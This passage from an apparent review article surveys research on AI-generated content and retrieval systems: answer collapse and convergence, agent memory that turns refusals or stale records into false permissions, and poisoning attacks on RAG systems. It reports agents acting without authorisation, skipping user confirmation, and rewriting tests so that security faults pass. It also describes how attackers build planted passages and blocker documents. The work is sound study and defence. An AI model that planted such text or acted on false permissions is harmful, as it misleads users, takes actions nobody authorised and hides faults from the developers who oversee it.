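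The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what less accurate generated pages would do. It also didn't measure diversity directly, since the three rates count how many pages a model wrote, not how many different facts or opinions those pages contain. The loss of diversity is still plausible, because twenty articles based on the same ten pages can add very little new information.

In a separate test, the researchers added pages meant to mislead. The generator wrote them without access to the originals, and another step replaced facts with plausible but wrong alternatives. Of these pages, 38.4% were correct. BM25 gave them 24% of the top ten places when they made up half the pool and 19% when they made up two-thirds. The language-model ranker gave them at most 0.1%.

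Even when BM25 passed misleading pages to the answering model, the model gave them at most 0.5% of its citations. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the misleading pages. They may be right, since a page can influence a model that doesn't cite it. But accuracy with the language-model ranker also fell, from 68.4% to 66.6%, when almost no misleading pages were reaching the model. A change of two or three points could therefore be mostly noise.

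Yu and colleagues present the two tests as stages of a single process: well-written generated pages first take over the results, and harmful ones then enter them. But they ran the tests separately, starting each from the same ten Google results. They never added misleading pages to a pool already dominated by optimised pages, so the paper doesn't show that the first stage causes the second.

### Answers that stop varying

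Druck and Smith measured diversity more directly by asking the same question ten times in every round and comparing the answers. They started with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited, and in each round they fed articles based on the model's answers back to it in one of three ways:

- In Replace All, articles based on the latest answers replace every page at once. This is the closest to model collapse.
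- In Replace One, a single article replaces one original page per round, so the originals disappear gradually.
- In Search, the originals stay in a pool and the researchers add one article per round. A search tool picks the ten most relevant chunks, so new articles have to compete with the originals.

For questions about named things, such as products or restaurants, Druck and Smith called a round collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same ones. For more general advice questions, GPT-5.2 compared ten pairs of answers, and the round counted as collapsed if GPT-5.2 judged every pair to be paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of questions with collapsed answers before any self-authored page was added and at the end.

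| Simulation and model | Named things, start | Named things, end | General advice, start | General advice, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0 | 88.1 | 29.8 | 91.2 |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0 | 88.1 | 21.1 | 94.7 |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0 | 77.2 | 31.6 | 75.4 |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 68.9 |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 91.7 | 11.1 | 97.8 |
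| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7.0 | 73.9 | 7.8 | 83.3 |

In total, 1,216 of the 1,528 runs (79.6%) ended in collapse. The percentages in the table imply that about 126 runs were already collapsed at the start, so the self-authored pages can't have caused every collapse. But when the simulation ran without adding such pages, answers varied only as much as expected by chance.

Answers to the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" illustrate collapse. With the original pages, GPT-5.2 named Kai Cenat in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. By the fifth round, all ten answers named the same streamers, including xQc but not Ninja, who had often appeared at first. Druck and Smith ran the simulation nine times and got a different final set of streamers each time, so the result depended partly on chance.

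Names that appeared in few of the first ten answers were the most likely to vanish, but even those in all ten dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time. In a run about the best video games ever made, *Half-Life* went from all ten answers to none. Questions whose first answers mentioned many different names were somewhat more resistant to collapse.

These results are about diversity, not accuracy. There is no correct list of the best streamers, and the paper doesn't test whether the final answers were worse than the first ones. A user who asks once might not notice any difference, but users as a group see fewer options because they all now get the same list, and some streamers and restaurants no longer appear on it.

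The simulations also left out the pages that other people constantly publish on the real web. Every new page came from the model's own answers. Druck and Smith say that simulating outside content would have required too many extra assumptions, and they expect AI-generated content to make up a growing share of the web anyway. But that is still very different from a web where every new page is generated, because a diner's new review could bring a forgotten restaurant back into the answers, which could not happen in these runs. The search version is the most realistic, but even there the pool started small and gained a page written by the model every round for up to 30 rounds.

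Axios also points out that the research is not peer-reviewed and that Graphite, the company behind it, has a stake in the subject because it advises businesses on how to become more visible in AI search. But Druck and Smith made several choices that worked against their result. For example, early trials used the model's raw answers as pages, which led to faster collapse, and they switched to full articles because they thought the comparison unfair. Their data are public, so others can check the results. The simulations show that answers can collapse when a model keeps retrieving its own articles. They don't show that commercial chatbots are already collapsing, and Druck and Smith don't claim that they are.

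### Does a model prefer its own pages?

Surprisingly little self-authored text was enough to cause collapse in these simulations. After Replace One had swapped a single page, 22.8% of the questions about named things had collapsed. The figure was only slightly higher, at 28.7%, for Replace All, which had swapped every page by then.

Druck and Smith found that the model cited self-authored pages at a rate of 38.9% in that round, compared with 9.4% for original pages that GPTZero classified as AI-generated and 7.4% for human-written ones. Source bias can't explain the gap, because no retriever was involved. They also left out web addresses and shuffled the pages each round, so the model couldn't have been responding to a familiar site or a fixed position.

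Self-authored pages had a higher citation rate than originals even among pages of similar quality. GPT-5.2 scored every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and self-authored pages scored higher on most of them, especially on how directly they answered the question, where the average gap was 1.23 points. To account for this, Druck and Smith compared only the 193 pages with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Among these, the citation rate was 38.2% for self-authored pages and 13.3% for originals. A regression that controlled for all eight scores gave a similar result. Being self-authored added about 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate, while being written by AI in general added nothing.

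Druck and Smith interpret this as self-preference, a tendency that earlier researchers had found when models judge their own writing. That is plausible, but the quality scores may not rule out another explanation. The model had read all the original pages and combined them into one answer before writing its article, so the article supports almost everything the model is likely to say next, while each original supports only part of it. Even a model with no preference for its own style could therefore cite the article over the originals. Druck and Smith's other trials also fit this explanation, because collapse was less common when the search tool returned smaller chunks, which contain less of the complete answer.

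An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one model an article that another model had written in the same way. If the first model cited that article as often as its own, authorship would not be the cause. Druck and Smith list this experiment as future work. The result matters for the web because a preference for one's own text would affect only pages from the same model, while a preference for complete summaries would also favor pages from other models and good pages written by people.

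A commercial system provides some evidence that AI-written pages in general get cited more. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's AI Overviews on subjects where bad information can do serious harm. Google cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even after controlling for search rank. The difference came mainly from cited pages that were not among the retrieved results. This seems to conflict with Druck and Smith's regression, in which AI authorship alone had no effect. If Google's own models wrote some of the AI-generated pages, self-preference could explain part of the difference, but nobody knows how many they wrote.

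### Do different models converge?

Models from different companies read one another's text on the web, whereas each model in Druck and Smith's runs read only its own articles and the original pages. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this mixing in *LLM Web Dynamics* with three small models, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, from companies in the United States, China and France. The models shared a store of text that began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrency (seven positive, seven neutral and six negative). In each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the store, wrote 40 one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin and added one of them to the store.

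The researchers turned the answers into embeddings, averaged them for each model and measured how far apart the averages were. A combined measure of these distances fell from about 20 to about 5. At first, Llama's answers predicted that the price would stay around $30,000, DeepSeek's described companies such as PayPal and Tesla adopting cryptocurrency, and Mistral's mentioned regulation and new digital currencies. By the end, the answers from all three models predicted, in nearly the same words, mainstream adoption and institutional integration despite "market volatility and security concerns". Each model's 40 answers had also become almost identical to one another.

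No retriever was ranking the posts, so neither source bias nor a search engine's preferences could have caused the convergence. Wang and colleagues explain it with a simplified mathematical version, in which each model is a mixture of the same bell curves but gives them different weights. Reading examples from the shared store moves every model's weights towards the store's average. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights that two models give to one of the curves, and each model reads k examples per step, then on average

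wᵢ(t+1) − wⱼ(t+1) ≈ (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × [wᵢ(t) − wⱼ(t)]

For large k, the factor is close to 1/e, or 0.37, so each step removes almost two-thirds of the expected gap. The expected gap therefore goes to zero, but that doesn't in general justify the proof sketch's conclusion that the size of the gap does too, because positive and negative gaps can average out to zero. The gaps did shrink towards zero in the researchers' runs of this simplified version.

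Wang and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and they say that convergence is neither good nor bad in itself. But convergence does mean that agreement between different companies' chatbots may not be real corroboration, because the chatbots may have drawn on the same posts.

The experiment is small, with one question and short answers, and part of the convergence may come from the number of posts each model read rather than from generated text. The store grew from 20 posts to about 200, so by the end each model was reading about 100 posts at a time instead of ten. Two large random samples from the same store resemble each other more than two small ones do, whoever wrote the posts. A comparison run that added human posts at the same rate would show how much of the convergence came from the models reading one another's posts.

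## How can an agent's own records lead to unauthorised actions without an attacker?

Factual errors in a store lead the system that reads it to give wrong answers, but if the store also records what an agent may do, a summarising error can lead the agent to spend money or delete files without permission. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites an email agent that deleted more than two hundred messages in February 2026, although its owner had only asked it to review them. The owner had also told it to confirm before acting, but the software dropped that instruction when it condensed the conversation to save space.

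Cerruti and colleagues study cases where an agent takes an action because its memory shows the action as permitted, although the real history does not permit it. They call this endogenous authorization laundering, "endogenous" because the false permission arises inside the system without an attacker planting it.

### A catering order

In the paper's main example, an approver lets a buyer purchase lunches and coffee from a caterer, TableWorks, for up to $6,000. A later amendment narrows the permission to lunches. Then the company's purchasing software lists TableWorks under lunches and reception refreshments. This listing is only a supplier category and doesn't change what the buyer may purchase, but the model that maintains the agent's memory copies it into the permission record. When someone requests $6,000 of reception refreshments, the agent finds a matching permission and places the order.

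Anyone who reviewed only the last step would see an agent that checked for permission and found it. Cerruti and colleagues therefore built EAL-BENCH, a benchmark that tests the two steps separately. One model, the writer, turns a company's message history into a memory. Another, the executor, receives only that memory and a new request. An ordinary program keeps a hidden ledger of the genuine grants, amendments and revocations, and uses it to work out whether the request was authorised.

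False authority has formed if the memory permits an action that the ledger forbids. The share of unauthorised requests that end in laundering is then

P(false authority forms) × P(executor acts, given false authority)

The first factor depends on the writer and the second on the executor, so measuring both shows which one needs fixing.

The benchmark has 36 invented histories about purchasing, cybersecurity and financial trading, which the writer receives in 5 to 18 blocks. It also has 132 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair differ in one detail, such as the amount or the category, that makes one authorised and the other unauthorised. Testing both matters because an agent that refused everything would never break a rule but would be useless. Seven models served as writers and two as executors. Neither executor made a mistake when given correct memories.

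### Small updates do the damage

Some memories were free text, while others were structured, with fixed fields for details such as the buyer, supplier and spending limit. The writer either produced the memory once from the full history or updated it after each block, using only the new block and the previous memory. The percentages in the table are averages over the three fields.

| Memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
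|---|---|---|
| Structured, written once | 0.8 | 95.9 |
| Structured, updated incrementally | 27.7 | 94.5 |
| Free text, written once | 1.3 | 97.4 |
| Free text, updated incrementally | 14.9 | 90.2 |

An incremental writer can't reread the original messages, so a mistake in one update usually carries over to the next. Structured fields made the memory easier to check but not safer. With incremental updates, free text led to fewer unauthorised actions than structured memory, but it also blocked more legitimate ones, because about half of its updates exceeded the size limit and the system discarded them.

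When a structured memory contained a false permission, the executors acted on it in 386 of 390 trials (99.0%). When Cerruti and colleagues replaced only the memory with a correct one, the executors carried out the same unauthorised requests in one of 390 trials, which is strong evidence that the memory caused the actions. Choosing a different executor barely helped, because an executor that receives only the memory cannot tell a false permission from a real one.

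Giving the executor the raw history isn't a reliable solution either. Executors that read the complete history carried out 33.6% of unauthorised requests in cybersecurity and 13.0% in trading, far more than executors given a memory written once. A summary can apparently help, as long as its writer has seen the whole history.

One of the two main ways false authority formed, seen in purchasing and trading, was that writers treated a repeated statement of an old permission as a new decision. The researchers tested this with 108 additional purchasing histories, arranged in groups. Histories in the same group differed only in how many messages repeated the old permission after an approver had changed it. These messages came from colleagues or automated status lines, never from the approver. False authority formed for 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no repetitions, 17.5% with two and 13.4%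 with four.

In cybersecurity, the memory writers usually failed to save a genuine change to permissions. A duty officer would issue a signed list replacing all current permissions, but the memory software would reject the writer's update as too large or badly formatted, so the old permissions stayed active. In a test with four of the writers, doubling the memory's size cut unauthorised actions from 12.5% to 1.6%.

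### When a refusal becomes a permission

Working agents also log their actions, and those logs become part of the history that the memory draws on. To see how memory writers handle these log entries, Cerruti and colleagues added one to the history after each request and had the writer update the memory before the next request. They repeated the full set of requests three times. A comparison group received equally frequent notices with no content.

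In one run, the executor correctly declined to place an unauthorised $5,700 order for coffee service and passed the request to a human. A log line recorded this and the order's details. The writer then created an active permission for exactly that buyer, supplier, category and amount, citing only the log line that recorded the refusal.

Across all the runs, writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log, compared with four in the comparison group. Three language models judged what had gone wrong by majority vote. They attributed 271 of the 280 failures that entered through the log lines to the writer reading the agent's own past action as approval. One judge was also among the writers under test, and the judges sometimes disagreed about this explanation. Across all the failures they labelled in the study, one judge chose it 232 times and the other two 286 and 284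 times.

The agents' behaviour changed less. By the third round, they carried out unauthorised requests at a rate 2.7 percentage points higher than the comparison group, and legitimate requests at a rate 14.3 points lower. Genuine permissions had disappeared from some memories, especially in cybersecurity, and the researchers haven't traced which log lines caused this. An agent that reads its own log may therefore become less useful well before it takes noticeably more unauthorised actions.

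### What the safeguards cost

The researchers tested several changes to structured, incrementally updated memory. The table shows the percentage of requests carried out. Its overall columns give more weight to fields with more requests, so the starting figure is 23.5% here rather than 27.7%.

| Safeguard | Unauthorised, purchasing | Unauthorised, cybersecurity | Unauthorised, trading | Unauthorised, overall | Legitimate, overall |
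|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 10.5 | 45.9 | 23.5 | 93.1 |
| Source filter | 7.0 | 10.5 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 53.2 |
| Log of changes | 9.2 | 11.6 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 68.6 |
| Instruction to the writer | 8.5 | 20.4 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 89.1 |
| Extra notes field | 14.0 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 91.4 |
| Rebuild every three blocks | 5.6 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 95.2 |

The source filter keeps a permission only if every message it cites comes from someone entitled to grant it. It therefore deletes a valid permission if the record also cites a colleague who can't grant it, and in purchasing the agents carried out only 12.8% of legitimate requests. The filter also misses records that cite the right person but omit a later revocation. In the log of changes, the writer lists only what changed in each block, and a program works out the current permissions. The program made no errors when given a correct list, but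 writers often left changes out, and in trading the agents carried out only 24.4% of legitimate requests.

The instruction is one sentence telling the writer to record only permissions that an authorised approver has granted. It worked well in purchasing and trading, with no loss of legitimate actions. In cybersecurity, where the problem was failed updates, it made more updates fail and nearly doubled the unauthorised actions. Nobody has explained why more updates failed.

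Rebuilding was the best of these options. Every third block, the writer starts again from an empty memory and reads the whole history so far, which requires 1.2 to 3.0 times as much input text. But the trading result overstates the method's benefit because those histories end on a rebuild. On the longer purchasing histories, where most of the failures occurred, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. That comparison comes from a single run, but it suggests that an operator should rebuild immediately before a risky action instead of on a fixed schedule. Each rebuild would require more input text as the history grows.

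These percentages don't estimate how often such failures happen in real companies. A language model helped write the cases, and the researchers refined them to be difficult. The executors also couldn't open the original messages that a permission cited, which a real agent might be able to do. But the histories were complete and made it unusually clear who had the authority to grant permission, so real histories could be harder to summarise.

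### When an agent stores its own mistake as advice

Agents also save lessons from past tasks, and following a saved lesson can break the rules. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is not allowed to use travel certificates to pay for changes to a reservation. It tries to do so, and the system rejects the payment. The agent blames the order of its steps, and stores advice to reorder them and try again. An accurate note about the failure would have been useful, but this one keeps the forbidden payment method. The researchers call this a self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes an error, endorses it when reflecting, and keeps it as guidance.

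To measure how common such traps are, three people checked stored lessons against records of simulated retail customer service, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. Traps made up 22.0% of lessons when the agent that had done the task wrote them alone, 11.0% when a model compared four attempts at the same task, and 5.0% with the researchers' own method, Execute-Distill-Verify, which stores a lesson only after other models approve it.

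Zhu and colleagues then chose new tasks for which the agent retrieved a confirmed trap, and ran them 60 times in each of three conditions. With the original lesson in place, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. Removing the lesson changed these figures to 30% and 55%, and correcting it changed them to 20% and 65%. The lesson made the error more likely, although the agent often made it even without the lesson. The figures don't describe typical tasks, because the researchers chose only tasks for which the agent retrieved a bad lesson.

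An agent can also record a bad lesson from a sound decision that failed by chance. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used 256 invented recurring tasks, each with two tools and a log showing that one was more reliable. In some of the scripted previous runs, the agent chose the more reliable tool, but it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note.

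The prompts in these sessions included the log, so the models could see the original evidence, unlike the executors in EAL-BENCH. Some of their choices were defensible, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool is currently broken. The effect fell from 18.1 to 4.2 percentage points when the record included a statement that failures were independent of one another. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed the effect, while five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed little or none. Using the same writing instruction after success and failure, and letting the writer say that nothing needed to change, cut the rate from 11.6% to 3.1%.

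### Permission that spreads from harmless sessions

A lesson can be right for the task that produced it and still cause harm in other tasks. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into new sessions with 200 high-stakes tasks, in which a careful agent would have had reason to check with the user first. The system prompt told the models to be careful with irreversible actions.

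The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the model acted without checking, averaged over everyday and coding tasks.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the earlier session | Model's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

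Part of the problem arose when the models wrote the notes. An AI judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. That rating is partly a matter of interpretation, because a user who complains about being asked repeatedly may well mean future sessions too, though presumably not large payments. But models also interpreted the memory too broadly when they used it. The transcripts still increased unsafe actions, even though they contained the user's exact words in their original context. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of sessions, not much below the 86.0% for the broadest notes. An operator who checks only the wording of notes will therefore miss much of the risk.

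In another experiment, the models spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests for code that worked correctly. They then faced 50 security checks and other safeguards where the test was right and the code was broken. Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did this in 82.3% of sessions with its own notes, compared with 3.2% without memory and 0.8% with transcripts, so nearly all the harm came from summarising the earlier sessions. One of the faults gave administrator rights to any unknown type of user. The five Claude models changed the test in 33 of 60 sessions with notes and this fault, and 30 of the changed tests required the program to let users of an unknown type delete things. Those tests would fail if a developer later fixed the code.

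Fable 5 resisted both of these effects better than the other models, hiding 5.3% of the faults. That figure is low partly because its safety filter ended 39% of the sessions early. Fable 5 was less resistant when judging arguments. After users complained that overly kind feedback had let them down, its notes led it to find flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments, whereas no model without memory did so in more than 4%.

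Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out harmful behaviour. They also loaded the note automatically every time, whereas a real agent might have hundreds of notes and retrieve only a few. Most of the models came from one company. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes, but it still acted without checking more often with those notes than with no memory.

### Errors that come back after deletion

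Deleting a bad note may not fix the problem, because the agent may already have acted on it many times. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that an agent's store often contains trajectories, which are step-by-step records of past tasks, as well as rules inferred from them. When a bad rule leads to mistakes, the trajectory records them. If someone then deletes the rule, the trajectory remains, and the agent may infer the same rule again when it next looks for lessons in its past work, a problem the researchers call error reproduction.

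This resembles the espresso company's problem, where a wrong figure remained in a handbook after the original article was gone, but here the copies are records of the agent's own behaviour. Rebuilding a memory from its full history could have the same problem if that history includes actions the agent took because of an earlier mistake.

As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues keep the trajectories but write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. They compared this with storing the guidance for later tasks, using two models on simulated household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The table gives the percentage of new tasks completed.

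| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding the stored guidance gave better results in all four comparisons, which is good evidence that such guidance can do harm. It is weaker evidence that agents reproduce earlier errors, because guidance could also lower success by being retrieved for tasks it doesn't suit. For the full cycle, the researchers report a statistical association between earlier rules and the rules agents inferred later. That fits their explanation, but a hard type of task could also produce similar bad rules at different times without one causing the other.

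For this analysis, each trajectory was labelled with the stored rules that were in the agent's context at the time. An operator who kept such labels could delete a bad rule and then find every trajectory it might have affected, although the labels wouldn't show whether the agent had followed the rule.

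## How does text planted in a corpus steer later answers?

A poisoning attack works only if the retriever selects the planted text and the text then changes the model's answer. The misleading pages in Yu and colleagues' simulation mostly failed at the retrieval stage, at least when a language model did the ranking. Attackers who write for both stages succeed much more often.

### The retrieval and generation conditions

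Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks M questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a false answer Rᵢ for each, then adds a set of passages G to the database D. The attacker wants to maximise

(1/M) Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ]

where E(Qᵢ, D ∪ G) is the set of k passages that the retriever returns from the enlarged database, and 1[…] equals 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise.

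Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from this. The retrieval condition requires the planted passage to be among the k passages that the retriever returns for the target question. The generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when the planted passage is its only context. A real system would supply other passages too, but a planted passage that produces the false answer on its own is more likely to produce it alongside them.

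The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would rank very high but tell the model nothing. The researchers therefore build each passage from two parts, S, which resembles the question, and I, which presents the false answer as fact. In the black-box version, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, S is simply the question. In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the retriever and chooses S to maximise

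Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S ⊕ I))

where f_Q and f_T produce the embeddings of the question and the passage, and ⊕ joins the two parts.

Planting each part separately shows why an attacker needs both. The table gives black-box results as percentages for Natural Questions (NQ), MS MARCO and HotpotQA, a collection whose questions require facts from more than one passage.

| Planted text | NQ, retrieved | NQ, false answers | HotpotQA, retrieved | HotpotQA, false answers | MS MARCO, retrieved | MS MARCO, false answers |
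|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100 | 3 | 100 | 6 | 100 | 2 |
| False claim only | 48 | 69 | 99 | 100 | 36 | 57 |
| Both | 96 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 91 |

On HotpotQA, the false claim worked just as well without the question attached, so an honest mistake could also meet both conditions if it is close enough to what people ask.

For these results, the researchers planted five passages per question in databases of 2.7 million (NQ), 5.2 million (HotpotQA) and 8.8 million passages (MS MARCO). They used 100 questions from each collection, and Google's PaLM 2, which is now obsolete, answered them. On a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack had success rates of 94% to 100%. An attempt counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, which is slightly generous. When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers to the NQ questions by hand, the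 attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

The attacker in this study can't read the database or query the model, but must be able to add text and have a good idea of what people will ask. The exact wording matters less, since the attack still succeeded 87% of the time when the researchers rephrased the NQ questions after planting the passages. As evidence that attackers can get text into a database, Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An attacker can't edit a private database this way and would need to be an insider or find some indirect way in.

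The damage is also hard to notice. When the researchers asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the retriever returned a planted passage for only 0.3%, and none of the answers changed. An operator who tested the system on a random sample of questions would probably find nothing wrong.

### Why five passages can outweigh millions

Suppose the espresso company's assistant searches a database as large as the one for NQ, with 2,681,468 passages, and gives the model the best five. A rival plants five passages saying that the K4's filter lasts 1,000 litres. A customer then asks how long the filter lasts, and the retriever scores the passages like this:

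| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Does the model read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Five planted passages | 0.89–0.93 | Yes |
| 6 | The manual's filter table | 0.81 | No |
| 7 | An article on descaling the K4 | 0.74 | No |
| 8 onwards | Everything else | Below 0.74 | No |

About two in every million passages are planted, but they are the only ones the model receives. Adding another ten million passages on other subjects wouldn't change this, because none of them would score above 0.89 for this question. The attacker competes only with the handful of passages that answer the same question.

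An attack can succeed without planting all five of the passages that the model reads. In the study's technical report, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the success rate on NQ was 48% when one of the five passages was planted, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with all five. The rates for the other two collections were similar.

Some attacks failed because the model also read a genuine passage with the correct answer. When asked who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?", GPT-4 read a planted passage naming John Newton and a genuine one naming William Chatterton Dix, and correctly answered Dix. Reading more passages makes it more likely that a genuine one is included, but it takes more computation and only partly prevents the attacks. When the model read 50 passages for each HotpotQA question, only five of them planted, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

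*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, which reduces the attack to one planted text per question. In the stronger of its two versions, CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the planted text to read like ordinary reference material.

### Documents that make a system refuse

An attacker may prefer that a system give no answer. The rival could plant a document that makes the espresso company's assistant decline to answer questions about its warranty, and customers would probably assume the assistant lacked the information. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) calls this a blocker document and shows that a single one can make a system refuse to answer a chosen question.

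Blocker documents must meet the same two conditions, with a refusal as the target answer. The simplest kind contains an instruction to refuse, a form of prompt injection. For another kind, a separate language model writes text meant to make refusal seem appropriate. The paper's new method repeatedly adjusts the document based only on the target system's replies. This was effective, but its documents are easy to detect. The paper leaves open whether anyone can write a natural-looking blocker without an explicit instruction or help from another model, and whether one document could block a whole class of questions.

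Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested all three kinds on NQ in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The system refused 85% of the target questions when the instruction was planted, 87% with the text from a separate model and 59% with the repeatedly adjusted documents.

The benchmark also covers attacks that make a system refuse every question containing a certain phrase. These attacks need more access, usually a copy of the retriever, and their success varied widely. One of them, Phantom, never worked on NQ when the retriever compared embeddings by cosine similarity, but succeeded 97% of the time when the retriever used the dot product, which also gives higher scores to longer embedding vectors. An attack's success rate may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on a system with different settings.

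A refusal caused by planted text usually does less harm than a false answer, but it is harder to recognise as an attack. *Machine Against the RAG* points out that existing safety and trustworthiness metrics don't measure resistance to attacks that cause refusals. A metric that rewards a system for admitting ignorance might even count these refusals in its favour.

### How much does the design of the system matter?

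The benchmark ran 13 attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini answering from the top five passages. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the NQ questions, compared with 97% in the original study. The retriever returned 96% of the planted passages in both cases, so the gap must come from the generation stage or from the scoring. The benchmark paper attributes the gap to the choice of model, but it also used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers, which may be stricter than searching the output for the false answer. Across ten models from that period, the success rate ranged from 54% to 76%.

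Many newer systems do more than retrieve once and answer. The next table shows the success rates, in percent, of three attacks on NQ against the basic design and six others. The blocker is the kind that contains an instruction.

| Design | What it changes | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG-AK | Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | Nothing | 62 | 88 | 85 |
| AAR | Uses a retriever adapted to language models | 66 | 89 | 87 |
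| SuRe | Summarises the evidence for several candidate answers | 48 | 63 | 47 |
| Adaptive-RAG | Adjusts retrieval to the question's complexity | 55 | 83 | 85 |
| IRCoT | Alternates between reasoning and retrieval | 60 | 87 | 85 |
| RQ-RAG | Refines the search query | 70 | 73 | 2 |
| FLARE | Retrieves only when it seems necessary | 11 | 12 | 2 |

Most of the components added to basic RAG did little against false claims, because these systems still treat whatever they retrieve as reliable. The blocker almost never worked on RQ-RAG, but RQ-RAG was slightly more vulnerable than basic RAG to PoisonedRAG, so resistance to one kind of attack doesn't imply resistance to another.

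FLARE did best because it often skips retrieval and relies on what the model learned in training, but this also means it makes less use of good documents. On a version of NQ with many added correct passages, FLARE answered 77% of questions correctly under the same PoisonedRAG attack, while basic RAG answered 89%. FLARE would also be a poor choice for questions that a model can't answer from memory, such as how long a K4 filter lasts.

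The database's other contents mattered more than most of the design changes. When Zhang and colleagues added five relevant passages for each target question, PoisonedRAG's success rate on basic RAG fell from 62% to 11%, and a larger addition cut it to 3%. The added passages displaced some of the planted ones from the retrieved results, and the rest appeared alongside several passages giving the correct answer. In the original NQ database, most questions had only one correct passage in the top five. CorruptRAG-AK remained more effective, with its success rate falling from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

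This is encouraging for well-documented subjects, but the researchers knew which questions the attacker had chosen and added correct passages for those. A real operator would need that many correct passages for every question an attacker might pick. Rare questions, such as ones about a minor product or a local official, would remain vulnerable.

### Poisoning pages that agents already read

All of these experiments assume the attacker can add documents to the database. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies an attacker who only needs to post a comment. Deep-research agents answer a question by running many web searches and writing a long report with citations. Their searches vary from run to run, so an attacker can't predict them, but on many topics the searches keep returning the same pages that the public can edit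 or comment on, such as Reddit threads and YouTube videos.

The researchers measured this with 176 questions in 11 groups, on topics such as antivirus software, brunch and how to cancel Comcast's internet service. For each page, they calculated recurrence, the share of a group's questions for which the agent retrieved that page. User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) retrieved. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. Someone who commented on a page like that could reach people asking many different questions without knowing how they would phrase them.

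In exchange, the attacker loses control over retrieval. The probability that a report mentions the attacker's product is

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

where exposure means that the agent retrieved the altered page. The two factors correspond to the retrieval and generation conditions, but here the attacker relies on the page's existing popularity to meet the first.

The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to one page's snippet. They changed nothing on the web itself, to avoid misleading real people. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

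| Agent | Retrieved the altered page (%) | Mentioned the invented name, if retrieved (%) | Mentioned it, all reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |

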